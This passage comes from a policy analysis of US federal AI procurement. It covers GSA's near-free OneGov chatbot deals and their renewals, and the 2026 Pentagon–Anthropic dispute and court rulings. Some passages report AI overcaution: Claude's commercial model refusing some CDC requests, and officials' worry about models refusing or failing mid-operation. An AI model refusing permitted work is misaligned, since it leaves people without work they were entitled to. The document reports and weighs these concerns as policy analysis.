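These numbers also give a rough estimate of when a developer would refuse a safety term. If its profit margin is the same on public and private sales, a company in Anthropic's position would lose less by giving up all its public business than by accepting a term that reduced its private sales by more than about 3 percent. Terms that affect only the government's version of a model would usually stay below that threshold, but a rule that delayed every release might not.

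The government's share of revenue could grow. Anthropic's public-sector revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company expected it to reach several billion dollars within five years. Meanwhile, some commercial growth has slowed. OpenAI's annualized revenue did not change between September and November 2026, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65 percent in October, or about 22 percent annualized. But Anthropic's total revenue has quadrupled since March, so its public-sector revenue would have to grow just as fast to keep the same share.

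### Influence that spending figures miss

The government may still matter more to developers than its spending suggests. Classified work is the clearest example, because only the state and its contractors can buy it. A developer that has set up cleared facilities cannot use them to serve ordinary customers, so it has more to lose if the government leaves. But rivals without such facilities cannot compete for the work, which leaves the government with fewer alternatives. The Defense Department accounts for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, including classified sales, so those sales would have to grow a great deal to change the company's priorities.

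The government can also use its contracts to influence what other companies buy. Its total contract spending is more than 100 times its AI obligations. Anthropic told the court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. The government uses purchasing power when it requires a contractor to use or avoid a certain model in its government work, but forbidding the contractor to do any business with the model's developer is closer to a sanction. Defense Secretary Hegseth's announcement, read literally, would have forced a chip company to stop selling Anthropic the chips Anthropic needed to survive, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

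The effect can spread through reputation to buyers with no connection to defense. Anthropic's chief commercial officer told the court that the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Nolan reports that the prospectus still warned in October that customers might delay or abandon purchases, or ask for extra contractual protection.

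Anthropic kept growing despite these losses. Its annualized revenue rose from $19 billion in March to $81 billion in November, although it might have grown faster without the dispute. Customers were reacting to a presidential order and a national security designation, which are much more alarming than an agency choosing another supplier, so the episode does not show how losing an ordinary contract would affect a developer's reputation.

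The state's strongest powers over developers are separate from its purchasing. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for all its customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. An agency could not have stopped private customers from using the models by canceling its own contract.

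Such powers also have drawbacks. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that unpredictable intervention has a "chilling effect" on research and might make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. That hesitation would make AI safer only if the company used the time for testing.

The government also has influence over AI developers through chips and energy. It can restrict who receives advanced chips, and its decisions on permits and electricity affect how quickly developers can build data centers. Both matter to a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity. These regulatory powers apply even to a developer that sells nothing to the government.

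Officials could still bring them into a contract negotiation. In the worked example, A's outside option is zero and it charges 25. Suppose officials hint that refusing a deal would cost A 30 in other business, so its outside option falls to −30 and the gain from agreeing rises from 10 to 40. A's profit is then −30 + 20 = −10, so it charges only 10, half its cost. A would be accepting that price because of the threat to its other business, though the government would appear to be a very powerful buyer. The same threat could make a developer accept a safety test or drop a usage restriction.

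## Cheap AI offers to governments and what followed

Public-sector customers bring in only about 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue, yet in August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 or less. The offers came through OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates software prices for the whole government. The first offers expired in the autumn of 2026, so they can be used to test bargaining theory's prediction that a supplier charges little at first and more once its customers would find it hard to leave.

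### The first offers

OpenAI made the first offer, ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year (GSA, 2025). Six days later, GSA announced the same price for Claude, available to all three branches of government for up to a year. Anthropic included a version suitable for sensitive unclassified work and promised technical help setting it up. Google then charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. The standard package covered 1,000 users, and an agency could add more for free during the promotion, according to Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*.

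Elon Musk's company xAI then offered Grok for $0.42 per agency for 18 months, the longest term of any OneGov AI deal up to that point, and assigned its own engineers to help agencies adopt it. GSA described subscriptions that met federal security standards as an upgrade, so agencies got less for $0.42 than they did from Anthropic's $1 offer.

A difference of 58 cents doesn't matter to a federal agency, so developers competed on how long their offers lasted and how much help they included. With that help, employees also start using a product in their daily work sooner, as they did when Microsoft sent consultants after its free upgrades in 2021.

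GSA has described some of the terms inconsistently. It announced OpenAI's price as $1 per agency, but its *OneGov IT* page later listed $1 per user. An agency with 10,000 employees would pay $1 under the first description and $10,000 under the second, though even $10,000 is very little for a year of software.

### Buying-in under federal rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, has a section on buying-in, in which a company bids below cost and expects to recover the loss through contract changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. The regulation does not ban below-cost bids, but officials are supposed to get a price commitment for as much of the later work as is practical, for example through options at fixed prices, and to prevent the company from recovering its losses later.

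Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, applied this framework to OneGov in a March 2026 paper. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) summarizes her argument that a tiny price makes a deal look exciting and nearly risk-free. Employees then build the tool into their work, so an agency that wants to leave when the promotion ends has to undo months of habit as well as pay for a replacement. Tillipman calls this behavioral lock-in and thinks it matters more here than technical ties to one product. She warns that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," so they should settle the terms that apply after the promotion and plan a way out before they adopt anything.

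*GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) reports a claim, made in a legal challenge to the offers, that commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month. At those rates, the 1,000 users in Google's standard package would cost $240,000 to $420,000 a year instead of the promotional price of 47 cents.

Agencies also had little idea what they would pay in the second year. Carahsoft's page for Gemini said only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price. Its page for ChatGPT said that subscriptions would not renew automatically and the price depended on the number of users. Its page for Claude gave no renewal terms. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected suppliers to base their new prices on usage and to show what the service cost them to run. His expectation was reasonable, but the buying-in rules advise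 officials to get a commitment before the first contract begins.

The offers clearly meet half of the definition, since serving a busy agency for a year costs a company more than $1. The other half concerns what the companies expected to charge later, and no public evidence shows that they planned to overcharge. A developer might also accept a loss to learn what agencies need or to keep a rival from becoming the standard.

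A $1 price also makes it harder for an agency to enforce the contract. Agencies often hold suppliers to their terms by withholding payment, as the Pentagon did when F-35s were late. An agency that has paid $1 has nothing to withhold if the supplier is slow to report a security incident.

### The Ask Sage protest

In August 2025, Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells its own generative AI platform to agencies, filed bid protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. A bid protest asks GAO to rule that an agency has broken procurement law. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports that the company also protested Google's deal within days of its announcement. Ask Sage argued that the prices broke the rules for commercial products, avoided competition and would lock agencies in, and that the products did not meet federal security requirements.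 The security argument later gained some support, because ChatGPT did not get its Moderate security authorization until April 2026.

GAO dismissed the first two protests in December without considering any of these arguments. Its decision on the Anthropic offer, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), gives two reasons. First, GSA had changed the price list in an existing contract, held by Carahsoft, rather than awarding a new one, and GAO normally reviews awards and leaves later changes to the agency. Second, Ask Sage could not use the exception for changes that go beyond the scope of the original contract. Only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract can use it, and Ask Sage was a supplier that sold its platform through the contract.

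More than 300 other companies sell through that contract, and the same reasoning would apply to any of them that protested as a supplier. Carahsoft was unlikely to challenge its own deal. The dismissal therefore left open whether the prices were proper, and it showed other developers how to offer a very low price with little risk of a legal challenge. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports that Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained of "exploitative loopholes".

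GSA has responded to the complaint about competition by saying that agencies must still follow the normal ordering rules when they use a OneGov deal. But those rules let an agency place very small orders, such as a $1 order for ChatGPT, without collecting competing quotes. The low price therefore removed the step at which an official would have compared ChatGPT with other products.

### What happened when the offers expired

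Three weeks before its $1 offer ended, OpenAI agreed to a new deal that runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies pay by usage, at half the list price for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GSA says the deal has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped a $15 monthly charge per user. State, local and tribal governments can also use the deal.

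Anthropic extended its first offer by a month and then also switched to usage pricing, with a 40 percent discount and no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Google has kept its original price. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google extended its offer in September and again in November, two days after it had lapsed.

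GSA also began charging for its own platform, USAi, which was free until about the start of September 2026. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus whatever the developers charge for usage. GSA did not give the amount of the fee when asked, according to Will (2026) in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

GSA lists the current terms on its *Buy SI* page, where it calls AI "super intelligence." It last updated the page on November 25, 2026.

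| Product | First offer | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per agency for up to a year | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
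| USAi (GSA) | Free | Platform fee plus usage costs |

### Whether agencies were locked in

Prices rose after the introductory offers ended, as expected, but the renewals were milder than Tillipman feared. Agencies got 40 or 50 percent off the list price with no minimum spend, so an agency that stops using ChatGPT stops paying for it. Microsoft's customers, by contrast, moved from their free year to a much more expensive license than the one they had before it.

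The discount also ties the government's price to the commercial market. OpenAI cannot easily raise its list price for agencies that depend on ChatGPT without raising it for businesses, which switch readily. Klemperer's work on switching costs suggests that customers who are free to leave give some protection to those who are locked in. That protection lasts until the deals end around the start of 2029, when agencies will have used the products for more than three years. It also depends on the list price, because a percentage discount doesn't limit what OpenAI can charge for its next model.

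The bigger risk is growth in usage. Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees who each use $30 of tokens a month at list price. With a 50 percent discount, it pays $180,000 a year. If the employees build the model into more of their work and use three times as many tokens, the bill rises to $540,000 at the same price per token. The extra usage may be worth the money, so a rising bill does not prove that the agency is trapped. But the agency's bill does grow as it becomes more dependent on the model, and GSA warns buyers that usage costs can grow quickly.

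These bills are also hard to forecast. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner's warning that suppliers do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. Forrester, another analyst firm, adds that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Private companies face the same problem because usage pricing has been replacing per-user pricing for them too, so the change is not evidence that suppliers set out to trap governments.

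Google's extension provides an unusually good test of switching costs. Until the end of February 2027, the agency in this example can keep paying $180,000 a year for ChatGPT or use Gemini for 47 cents. If it stays with ChatGPT, then avoiding the cost of switching and keeping any advantages ChatGPT has for its work must together be worth about $180,000 a year to it. The leading models are close enough in quality that switching costs would appear high if most agencies kept their paid products and low if many moved to Gemini. Agencies that moved would face the same choice again when Google raises its price.

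To run this test, researchers would need to know how much each agency spends with each developer every month, how many agencies use more than one model for real work, and how many have moved a working system from one model to another. Very little of this is public. In May 2026 a GSA official said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the OneGov AI offers, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, but that figure doesn't show how many people use them. OpenAI reports more than a million government users, including state and local employees.

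Public federal spending records would not settle the matter. When an agency buys through the reseller Carahsoft, the record lists Carahsoft as the contractor, and a purchase through a cloud marketplace may be only one part of a larger cloud bill. GSA probably has the best data, from USAi, where employees can choose among models. It could publish how those choices change when a developer raises its price, without revealing what anyone typed.

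Agencies' documents can also help show why they chose a supplier. The Department of Health and Human Services has made a sole-source award to Anthropic, and a written justification could show whether it did so because of better test results or because of the cost of rebuilding existing systems.

Before the renewals, OneGov had made separate cloud deals, some of which reduce or waive the fees for moving data out. These should make leaving a cloud provider cheaper. GSA's catalog lists a full waiver from Microsoft and a 50% discount from Google. The discounts don't change employees' habits, but they lower one of the costs that kept British customers with the same cloud provider.

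### The claimed $1.4 billion in savings

GSA estimates that OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion by September 2026, including about $1.4 billion from the AI deals. It has not explained what it compared the promotional prices with, and the savings estimate depends on that baseline.

GSA's $1.4 billion estimate is about what a year's commercial subscription would cost for every federal employee with access to AI tools, whether or not they used them. GSA says about 3.5 million employees have gained access, so the estimate works out to $400 per person. A commercial AI platform at $20 to $35 a month costs $240 to $420 a year. GSA may have used another method that happens to give a similar figure.

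If it did count this way, most of the savings are money that agencies would never have spent. The first Brookings count, which covered contracts up to August 2023, totaled only $675 million in AI obligations across the whole government. At full price, an agency would probably have bought subscriptions for only a few teams. The real saving is what agencies would have paid for those subscriptions, plus the tool's value to other employees who found it useful.

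The total could also be too low in one respect. Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* reports that Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said some agencies may have used the OneGov prices to negotiate better deals of their own. She also predicted that OneGov prices would eventually rise. A fair account would subtract any later spending that agencies took on only because of the promotion, but nobody can calculate that until the usage deals have run for a while.

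### Who was left out

A company needs large financial reserves to give away a year of computing to the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI could treat the loss as marketing, but a small firm whose only product is a paid AI platform cannot match a price of $1. GSA says that OneGov lowers barriers for smaller companies and does not limit competition. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that this contract came in October 2026, more than a year after the first chatbot offers. The Maryland company, (US)AI, is unrelated to GSA's USAi platform, and its discounts last until September 2028.

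Resellers' work is changing more slowly, with license sales making up less of it. GSA wants to deal directly with software makers, partly to avoid resellers' markup, but it ran the early offers through resellers as a transition. OpenAI's new deal lets agencies order directly, through a reseller, or through a cloud marketplace. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's buying service, said agencies would still need resellers to install products, connect them to other systems and keep them secure.

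GSA's page of AI offers has no separate entry for companies that host open-weight models. An agency can still buy hosting through the general cloud contracts, and Amazon's OneGov deal includes up to $1 billion in credits for its cloud and AI services. But an official will find it hard to justify paying for servers and staff when Gemini costs 47 cents. An agency that never learns to run an open-weight model can't threaten to switch to one when the cheap offer ends. In the bargaining example, being able to run one halved the price of the leading product. GSA's proposed contract terms could add to the difficulty, since Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected that the terms might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

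### One government, many buyers

GSA describes OneGov as the government acting as one buyer, which is true only of the price negotiation. OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* says that each agency places and funds its own order, and GSA has not committed any agency to buy. GSA therefore cannot promise a developer large orders or threaten to move them to a rival, as the Air Force did with fighter engines. The discounts probably result more from competition among developers than from the government's size.

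Central negotiation also leaves some responsibilities unclear. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that a contract should spell out what each agency needs the supplier to do. Other current and former officials worried that nobody would know which agency was responsible for enforcing the terms. If GSA negotiated a requirement that suppliers report safety incidents, for example, each agency might assume that another was reading the reports.

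Anthropic's position in 2026 shows that the government does not act as a single customer. In February, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. A version of GSA's OneGov catalog from before the autumn renewals does not list Claude. A federal judge later ruled the administration's attempts to ban the company unlawful. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk concerned defense work, so civilian agencies could order Claude through GSA again. GSA signed the new deal in October, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Wilkinson describes the company's relations with civilian officials as apparently solid.

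This split gave the Pentagon little leverage when it acted alone, because it accounted for only about 30 percent of the public-sector revenue that Anthropic expected in 2026. Civilian agencies would have the same problem if they wanted a safety test that the Pentagon did not care about. But the split also let other departments keep using a product they found useful despite the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and it kept a third strong developer in the federal market.

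The British government instead signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Neither is legally binding or commits the government to buy anything, so neither exposes it to a price rise when a promotion ends. They do give the two companies early knowledge of what public services need, which could help them bid for later contracts. OpenAI's memorandum also provides for sharing technical information with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Britain obtained some cooperation on safety without first becoming a large customer, although a developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement more easily than from a contract.

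## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model in use on the military's classified networks, while military sales made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. The Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and by September rival models had replaced Claude in most of its classified work.

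### Four awards and one classified model

The dispute grew out of agreements the department signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, and the four companies would compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The department could give them test data and brief them on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for AI. In return, they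 would comment on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. Other developers would have had to bid for later work without that knowledge.

The agreements also required the developers to forecast the risks of their next models so that the department could avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She would rely on independent assessments instead. All four developers accepted the requirement, but their acceptance is weak evidence of the government's bargaining power because a forecast takes little effort to write and its quality is hard to check.

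The four agreements had similar terms, but Anthropic was ahead on classified networks, where the military was not yet using the other three companies' models in early March 2026. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Anthropic had connected its models to the software of Palantir, which already had approval for classified work. Microsoft's classified cloud could already run OpenAI's models, so approval alone had not led the military to use them there.

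The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the military had its own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

By January 2026, Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the military to use the model to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

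### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. Officials told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all the Pentagon's AI suppliers by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause prevents suppliers from prohibiting any use the law permits.

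Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He told officials that both limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail and did not question the military's expertise. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

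The department objected to giving a supplier any veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that the officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an attack might not have time to call.

Officials also cited two incidents. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later assured the department that the company did not object to that use. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Neither incident involved the two disputed limits, but they help explain why officials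 worried that a model might not work when they needed it.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since declaring the company a supply-chain risk implied that it endangered national security, while invoking the Act implied that it was essential to national security.

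After Anthropic refused, Trump gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Within days, the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and to write the ban into their contracts with suppliers.

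On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that the department's offer that week used some of Anthropic's own language on surveillance and autonomy.

### The terms rivals accepted

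Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". xAI and Google also reached agreements. In May, the department announced contracts with seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and the startup Reflection AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

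OpenAI says its agreement forbids the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. This list appears longer than Anthropic's. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the wording allows any use the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate if the contract forbids only what the law already forbids. In that case, OpenAI's promise to its employees and customers would place no further limits on the department.

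An early change to OpenAI's contract shows how much its protections depend on wording. The first version protected only Americans' "private information", which left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government can buy from data brokers. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that commercially acquired data was added to the protections within days. Since buying such data can be legal, a limit that covers it may go further than a promise to obey the law. The change also shows that the department would accept some added protection from a supplier it wanted to keep.

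The released version of OpenAI's classified agreement, dated February 27, has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The agreement provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands. These engineers could learn much more about how the military uses the model than Anthropic could from outside. But their stated job is to help the military use it, and nothing public indicates that they can report or stop a forbidden use.

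A more contentious document describes special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. The department released it to The Intercept in response to a request for final contracts only. A government lawyer at first confirmed that it was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says the document was an earlier draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the department agreed to remove it. The department says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The Intercept discloses that it has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI.

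Even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse requests. This demand concerned the model's tested behavior and was the opposite of most safety requirements. If that account is correct, the department also conceded a point that mattered to OpenAI. The two sides signed that amendment on February 6, three weeks before the break with Anthropic. At the time, the department still had Claude on its classified networks and was not using OpenAI's models there.

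The public cannot yet compare the four developers' terms for classified networks. None of the released Google or xAI documents has an oversight section, but as of September the government had not released those two companies' agreements for classified networks.

### How hard it was to replace Claude

Agencies varied widely in how long they took to replace Claude. On the day of Trump's order, GSA announced that it was immediately removing Anthropic's models from USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. A week later, the Treasury Department had none of the company's models left. These agencies could act quickly because turning off a chatbot is easy, especially on a platform that offers several. But an agency that turns off a chatbot still has to replace it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's AI.

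Classified work took much longer. After Hegseth's ban, US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. The military considered Claude a risk to its operations but still relied on it, probably because it had no replacement ready.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September. There seems to be no public confirmation that it did. The 180 days in the removal order had run out at the start of September, so the department missed its own deadline for roughly a tenth of the work, although lawsuits had complicated the order by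 then.

Moving nine-tenths of the work took about six and a half months, which suggests that switching models is difficult but manageable. By comparison, the Naval Sea Systems Command found no rival able to take over its cloud systems in time when its contract ran out in 2025. A model is easier to replace than a cloud service because the surrounding software can stay in place, as Maven did when the military changed the model inside it.

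The time a change takes is only a partial measure of the disruption, since a department at war can move quickly by spending heavily and delaying other projects. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members faced terminated contracts and had to redesign the products they sold to the government. Some companies found the change easier. One Anthropic partner, for example, moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model.

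Opinions of the replacements differ. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in presenting the move as a success. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent anonymously that work taking four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with Claude. But the official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, which could not run custom agents or work inside an email inbox, so the complaint is weak evidence that the new models are worse. A better test would give the old and new models the same tasks on the same platform.

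The government's interest in Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model announced in April, suggests that rival models did not match Anthropic's at every task. White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos that month, and according to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Rival models may have been close substitutes for analyzing documents but weaker at cybersecurity.

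Michael also told reporters that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind. Having a second model already running on its classified networks in January would have changed the negotiations, because both sides would have known that the department could leave Anthropic in weeks.

### Why two courts disagreed

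Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in a federal district court in California and the other in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The courts reached opposite results within a month of each other.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | September 25, 2026, by two judges to one |
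| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defense procurement law that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation | The designation |
| Must the supplier have bad intentions? | Yes | No |
| Did officials retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation blocked | Designation upheld |

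Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government in public. Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while officials cleared it for secret work and praised its products. Nobody raised a supply-chain risk until the disagreement reached the press. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal, and both attacked the company's ideology. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

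The memo's technical argument was that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, that an installed model does not change by itself, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government did not dispute this evidence. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's opaque AI model.

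Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, not open insistence on a contract term. The law also requires the secretary to consider milder measures first, and Lin found only boilerplate on that point. Anthropic should also have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reported.

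The D.C. Circuit had signaled a different approach in April by refusing to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

The D.C. Circuit's September decision depended partly on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as including skillful control and "deny" as including declining to allow something. Under this reading, a supplier that limits what its product will do can be a supply-chain risk whatever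 its motive, because the law concerns, in the majority's words, "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The majority also accepted the department's practical concern. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Evidence in the California case indicated that Anthropic could not remotely shut down an installed model. Katsas's concern applies better to refusals that a developer trains into a model before delivery, like those the CDC encountered.

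Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce a contract limit that the department finds unreasonable. Her objection also applies to ordinary software, because licenses commonly restrict how customers may use a program, and a definition that ignores motive could cover many vendors.

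The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also reached opposite conclusions about whether officials had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. Lin reviewed a wider set of actions, including the social media posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the department on national security and concluded that it had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

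On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal of Lin's earlier, temporary order had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The two sides do not appear to have settled.

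For now, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. It cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott, and civilian agencies can still buy Claude through GSA.

### Who should set the limits

The case for "any lawful use" begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. If each supplier set its own limits, the military would also have to track different rules for each model, and its powers would depend on which product it bought. Some critics of military AI partly share this concern. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies now make decisions about warfare that states are obliged to make, although she was equally worried about models with few safeguards.

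The argument is strongest where the law is clear and someone outside the department can enforce it. Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. An agency can legally buy a person's location history, and an AI model could combine millions of such records into something close to the surveillance that other laws restrict. The department's own lawyers usually decide first whether a secret program is lawful, and a court may never hear about it. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few outside checks on such a program.

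The argument about weapons is different because it concerns competence. A manufacturer that knows its product fails under certain conditions normally warns the buyer, and may refuse to sell it for that use. The department could reply that it tests models itself and can judge when they are ready. This reply would be more persuasive if the tests were public, although publishing them could also help an enemy.

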